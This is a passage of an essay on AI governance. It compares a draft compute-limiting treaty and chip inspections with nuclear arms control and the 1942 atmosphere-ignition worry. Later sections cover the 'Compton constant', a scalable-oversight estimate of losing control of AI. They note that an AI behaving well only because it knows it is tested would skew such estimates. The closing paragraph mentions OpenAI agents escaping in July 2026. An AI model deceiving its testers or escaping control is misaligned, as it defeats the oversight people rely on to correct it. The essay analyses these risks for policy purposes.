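In other ways chips are harder to control. They give off no radiation for a detector to pick up. An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and uranium enriched only for an ordinary power station will not make a bomb, but the same chips can run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next. Controls on the chips that trained a model also do little once its weights have leaked. Hatz's review finds no direct nuclear parallel for this.

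The draft treaty shows how these strengths and weaknesses combine. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Owners would have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The declaration threshold is that low because 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

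The table shows how easily governments could find undeclared chips, in the draft's judgment, and how long those chips would take to reach the banned level. It assumes that larger groups of chips work as efficiently as groups of 16.

| H100 chips in one place | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
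| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | On the edge of quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | Difficult | 2 years |

A country that hid 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in under two weeks, but a training run a hundred times larger would take those chips more than three years. Inspectors who found only the big data centres might miss a copy of a good 2025 model, but would probably catch an attempt to train something far beyond it. Nuclear inspectors have less room for error, because missing the uranium-235 for even one bomb would be a disaster.

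### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards, which looks more effective than hunting for hidden data centres. A registry would record who owns each chip and where it is, and inspectors would visit to confirm this. Cameras and guards could watch the chips between visits if inspectors could not come often enough to notice when any went missing.

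The draft treaty would make companies report the chips they have already bought, and governments would check sales records, monitor electricity use and question the technicians who build data centres. It would also allow inspections at short notice, on the expectation that the United States and China will each assume the other is hiding chips.

Knowing where the chips are does not tell an inspector what they are doing. The draft suggests several checks:

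- Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic.
- They could limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model required chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one did.
- Operators could declare what their chips had computed, and inspectors could repeat some of the work to see whether the results matched.

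Nuclear inspectors already do comparable work on a large scale. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment. In a study included in Hatz's review, Baker argues that checking AI could become no harder than the nuclear checks that have succeeded, provided governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

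One objection to inspection in 1946 was that inspectors would reveal targets. This matters less for AI, because intelligence services can probably already locate any data centre with more than about 10,000 H100s. But an inspector who repeats a company's computations might learn how it trains its models, and armies and spy agencies will not want foreigners near their computers. The draft therefore allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, although these are where a government would be most likely to cheat.

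The checks are also better at detecting training than at detecting what a finished model is working on. An inspector who confirmed that no chips were training a model would still need to find out whether thousands of copies of an existing model were designing its successor. In August 2025, when it seemed doubtful that models could do much to advance AI research, this problem could be left for later. By late 2026, Anthropic was using its models to help build new ones, so the problem is now a current one.

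### Limits on research

Limits on chips would gradually stop working if research continued. According to the draft treaty, better methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, 16 chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years. Some advances come all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

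The draft would therefore also restrict research. The restrictions would cover better ways of training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must prevent. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited kind. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue, and people could still use existing models.

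The draft's restrictions on AI research go well beyond anything physicists tried in the 1940s. Breit's committee stopped physicists from publishing certain results, but they could still do the research. The draft concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but says it is unfortunately necessary. Its closest precedent for scientists stopping work is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Those biologists could keep working in their field, whereas many AI researchers would lose their jobs. The draft suggests paying them to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists after the Cold War.

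To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential. Watching that many people is feasible, and British intelligence learned a good deal in 1943 by following Heisenberg's movements. But a few people with ordinary computers could look for a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. Frisch and Peierls changed what governments believed about the bomb with a few days' work on paper. Watching researchers will also reveal less as AI systems do more of the research themselves.

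The draft grew out of the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which holds that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks that argument into parts and finds that the book argues much less fully for two claims the policy needs: that a treaty is the best way to avoid catastrophe, and that governments must adopt one now. The draft does more to support them. Its best argument for acting quickly is that with every year of delay there are more chips to find and models are more capable, so the checks get harder. It is less persuasive on whether the treaty would last for the decades it might need to, and it acknowledges that the treaty might fail.

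### When a test might have destroyed the world

People feared the bomb mainly because of who might use it. Briefly in 1942, some of its designers also worried that a bomb might accidentally destroy the world.

That summer Oppenheimer and a few other physicists met at Berkeley to discuss a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion would make light nuclei fuse and release still more energy. Teller asked whether the same heat might make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If it did, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to cross the country by train to discuss it with Compton, who was at his holiday home in Michigan.

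Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any chance of ending humanity, even though he was pressing that June for a faster race against Germany. As Ord points out, a German test would have been just as dangerous as an American one. If Teller had been right, winning the race would not have protected anyone, and both sides would have had the same reason to stop.

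Hans Bethe worked on whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air and soon found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan (2015) in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test. Their argument resembles the one about k in a uranium chain reaction. A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses.

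Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they collide and fuse. The fast particles produced share their energy with the electrons around them, which radiate it as X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists estimated it from the size of the nucleus, which probably exaggerated the danger. Even with that estimate, the energy losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The margin, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter. But heating enough air to such temperatures would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and an explosion that large would have lost energy in an additional way.

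In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. For security reasons, some of them were not told directly what the measurements were for.

Ord gives the physicists credit for checking, but criticises how they did it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people checking wanted the bomb to go ahead. He suggests that a second team should have worked on the problem separately, and that someone should have had the job of making the strongest case against a test. He describes the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 as a warning against trusting such calculations. The bomb's designers expected an explosion equal to 5 million tons of TNT. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel, would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other isotope, and the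 explosion was three times as large as predicted.

The comparison is a little unfair to Konopinski and colleagues, who chose pessimistic values for what they did not know, while the Bravo designers assumed that an unknown was harmless. But pessimistic values protect only against wrong numbers, not against a process that nobody has thought of. The 1946 report acknowledged that the air might burn in some less simple way and called for more work, a year after the first test.

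### Three in a million

In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly lower.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) cannot see how any calculation could have produced such a figure. The 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton must have made the number up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe had insisted in a letter in the 1970s that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". According to Horgan, Bethe thought Buck had completely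 misunderstood Compton, who had never seen the calculations. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since he never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's life.

Kent is probably right about this, but what Compton said in 1959 is poor evidence that anyone applied such a rule in 1945. Writers also report the number differently. Horgan gives one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure, and a 2025 paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and three students gives three in a hundred thousand, ten times Buck's.

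Wherever the number came from, it raises the question of how much risk would have been acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all is equivalent, on average, to about 7,000 deaths. That might seem tolerable in a war that was killing far more people every day, if only people then alive counted. Kent would set a much stricter limit. He calculates that, to match the standards governments apply to radiation, the chance of a global catastrophe should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even with no value placed on future generations. Peacetime safety rules are a doubtful guide to decisions in a world war. Kent's more practical advice is that people should agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment, and that those who assess the risk should have no stake in the result.

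### The Compton constant

The fear that developers will lose control of AI resembles Teller's worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, because neither danger depends on who builds the technology. But ignition involved known particles and forces, so the physicists could write down the ways energy would enter and leave the air, and compare them. AI researchers have no equivalent calculation. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can yet work out from them how the model will behave in situations unlike those it trained on.

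In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and the students proposed a way to start filling the gap. They define the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control, and would estimate it as the chance that a chain of oversight fails. In such a chain, people or trusted systems supervise a somewhat stronger system, which then supervises one stronger still. They also point out that a developer may run the risk repeatedly, in which case the chance of keeping control falls exponentially. If each new system carried a 1 per cent risk (an invented figure), the chance of keeping control through 50 of them would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent.

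Tegmark wants the companies themselves to calculate the constant. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." PC Gamer reports that his own calculation gave a 90 per cent chance that a highly advanced AI would pose a threat.

His demand is reasonable, but the method can't deliver all that its name implies. The 90 per cent figure depends on a model of oversight that nobody has tested on a superintelligence, and the paper says that its framework still needs more realistic settings. The estimate would also be too low if a system behaved well because it knew people were testing it. The proposal's main value is that it would force companies to state their assumptions, so that outsiders could challenge those assumptions as nobody outside the bomb project could in 1945.

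It would also force someone to choose a limit. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent. Even the lower figure is more than 30,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton. Estimates like these are personal judgments and could be far too high, but even if 10 per cent were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be about 33 times that limit.

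People who accept such odds usually do so because they think a rival would take the risk anyway. But racing could fail the test in "The race argument applied to AI" even if China were certain to get there first. With r at 0.5, and if losing control would mean human extinction and be ten times as bad as a Chinese lead, racing would fail at any risk of losing control above about 5 per cent.

### Failed prophecies

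Sceptics reply that people have often predicted technological catastrophe and have usually been wrong. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, written in 2023 against an open letter calling for a six-month pause, lists several examples. In 1963 Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and the head of the Smithsonian Institution expected three quarters of animal species to be extinct by 2000. The article concludes that people are bad at foresight and should learn about AI by trial and error. It quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who asked why anyone would design controls before knowing how future AI might fail.

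This is a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a date for the end of the world. But the list leaves out people who underestimated nuclear technology. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed useful atomic power one day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, and the MAUD Committee greatly underestimated the bomb's force. A list of failed prophecies also could not include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. Russell's fear of nuclear war was not foolish, given the odds Kennedy later put on war during the Cuban crisis.

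The ignition scare would be a better example for the sceptics, since it frightened some very able physicists and turned out to be groundless. But Bethe dismissed it by working out what would have to happen for the air to burn and showing that it would not, rather than by pointing out that earlier prophets had been wrong. Nobody has shown in the same way that we will not lose control of AI.

Hanson's objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Trial and error works well for failures that people survive, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was one of them. It also gave researchers a real example of how these systems fail, which is the kind of evidence Hanson wanted to wait for.
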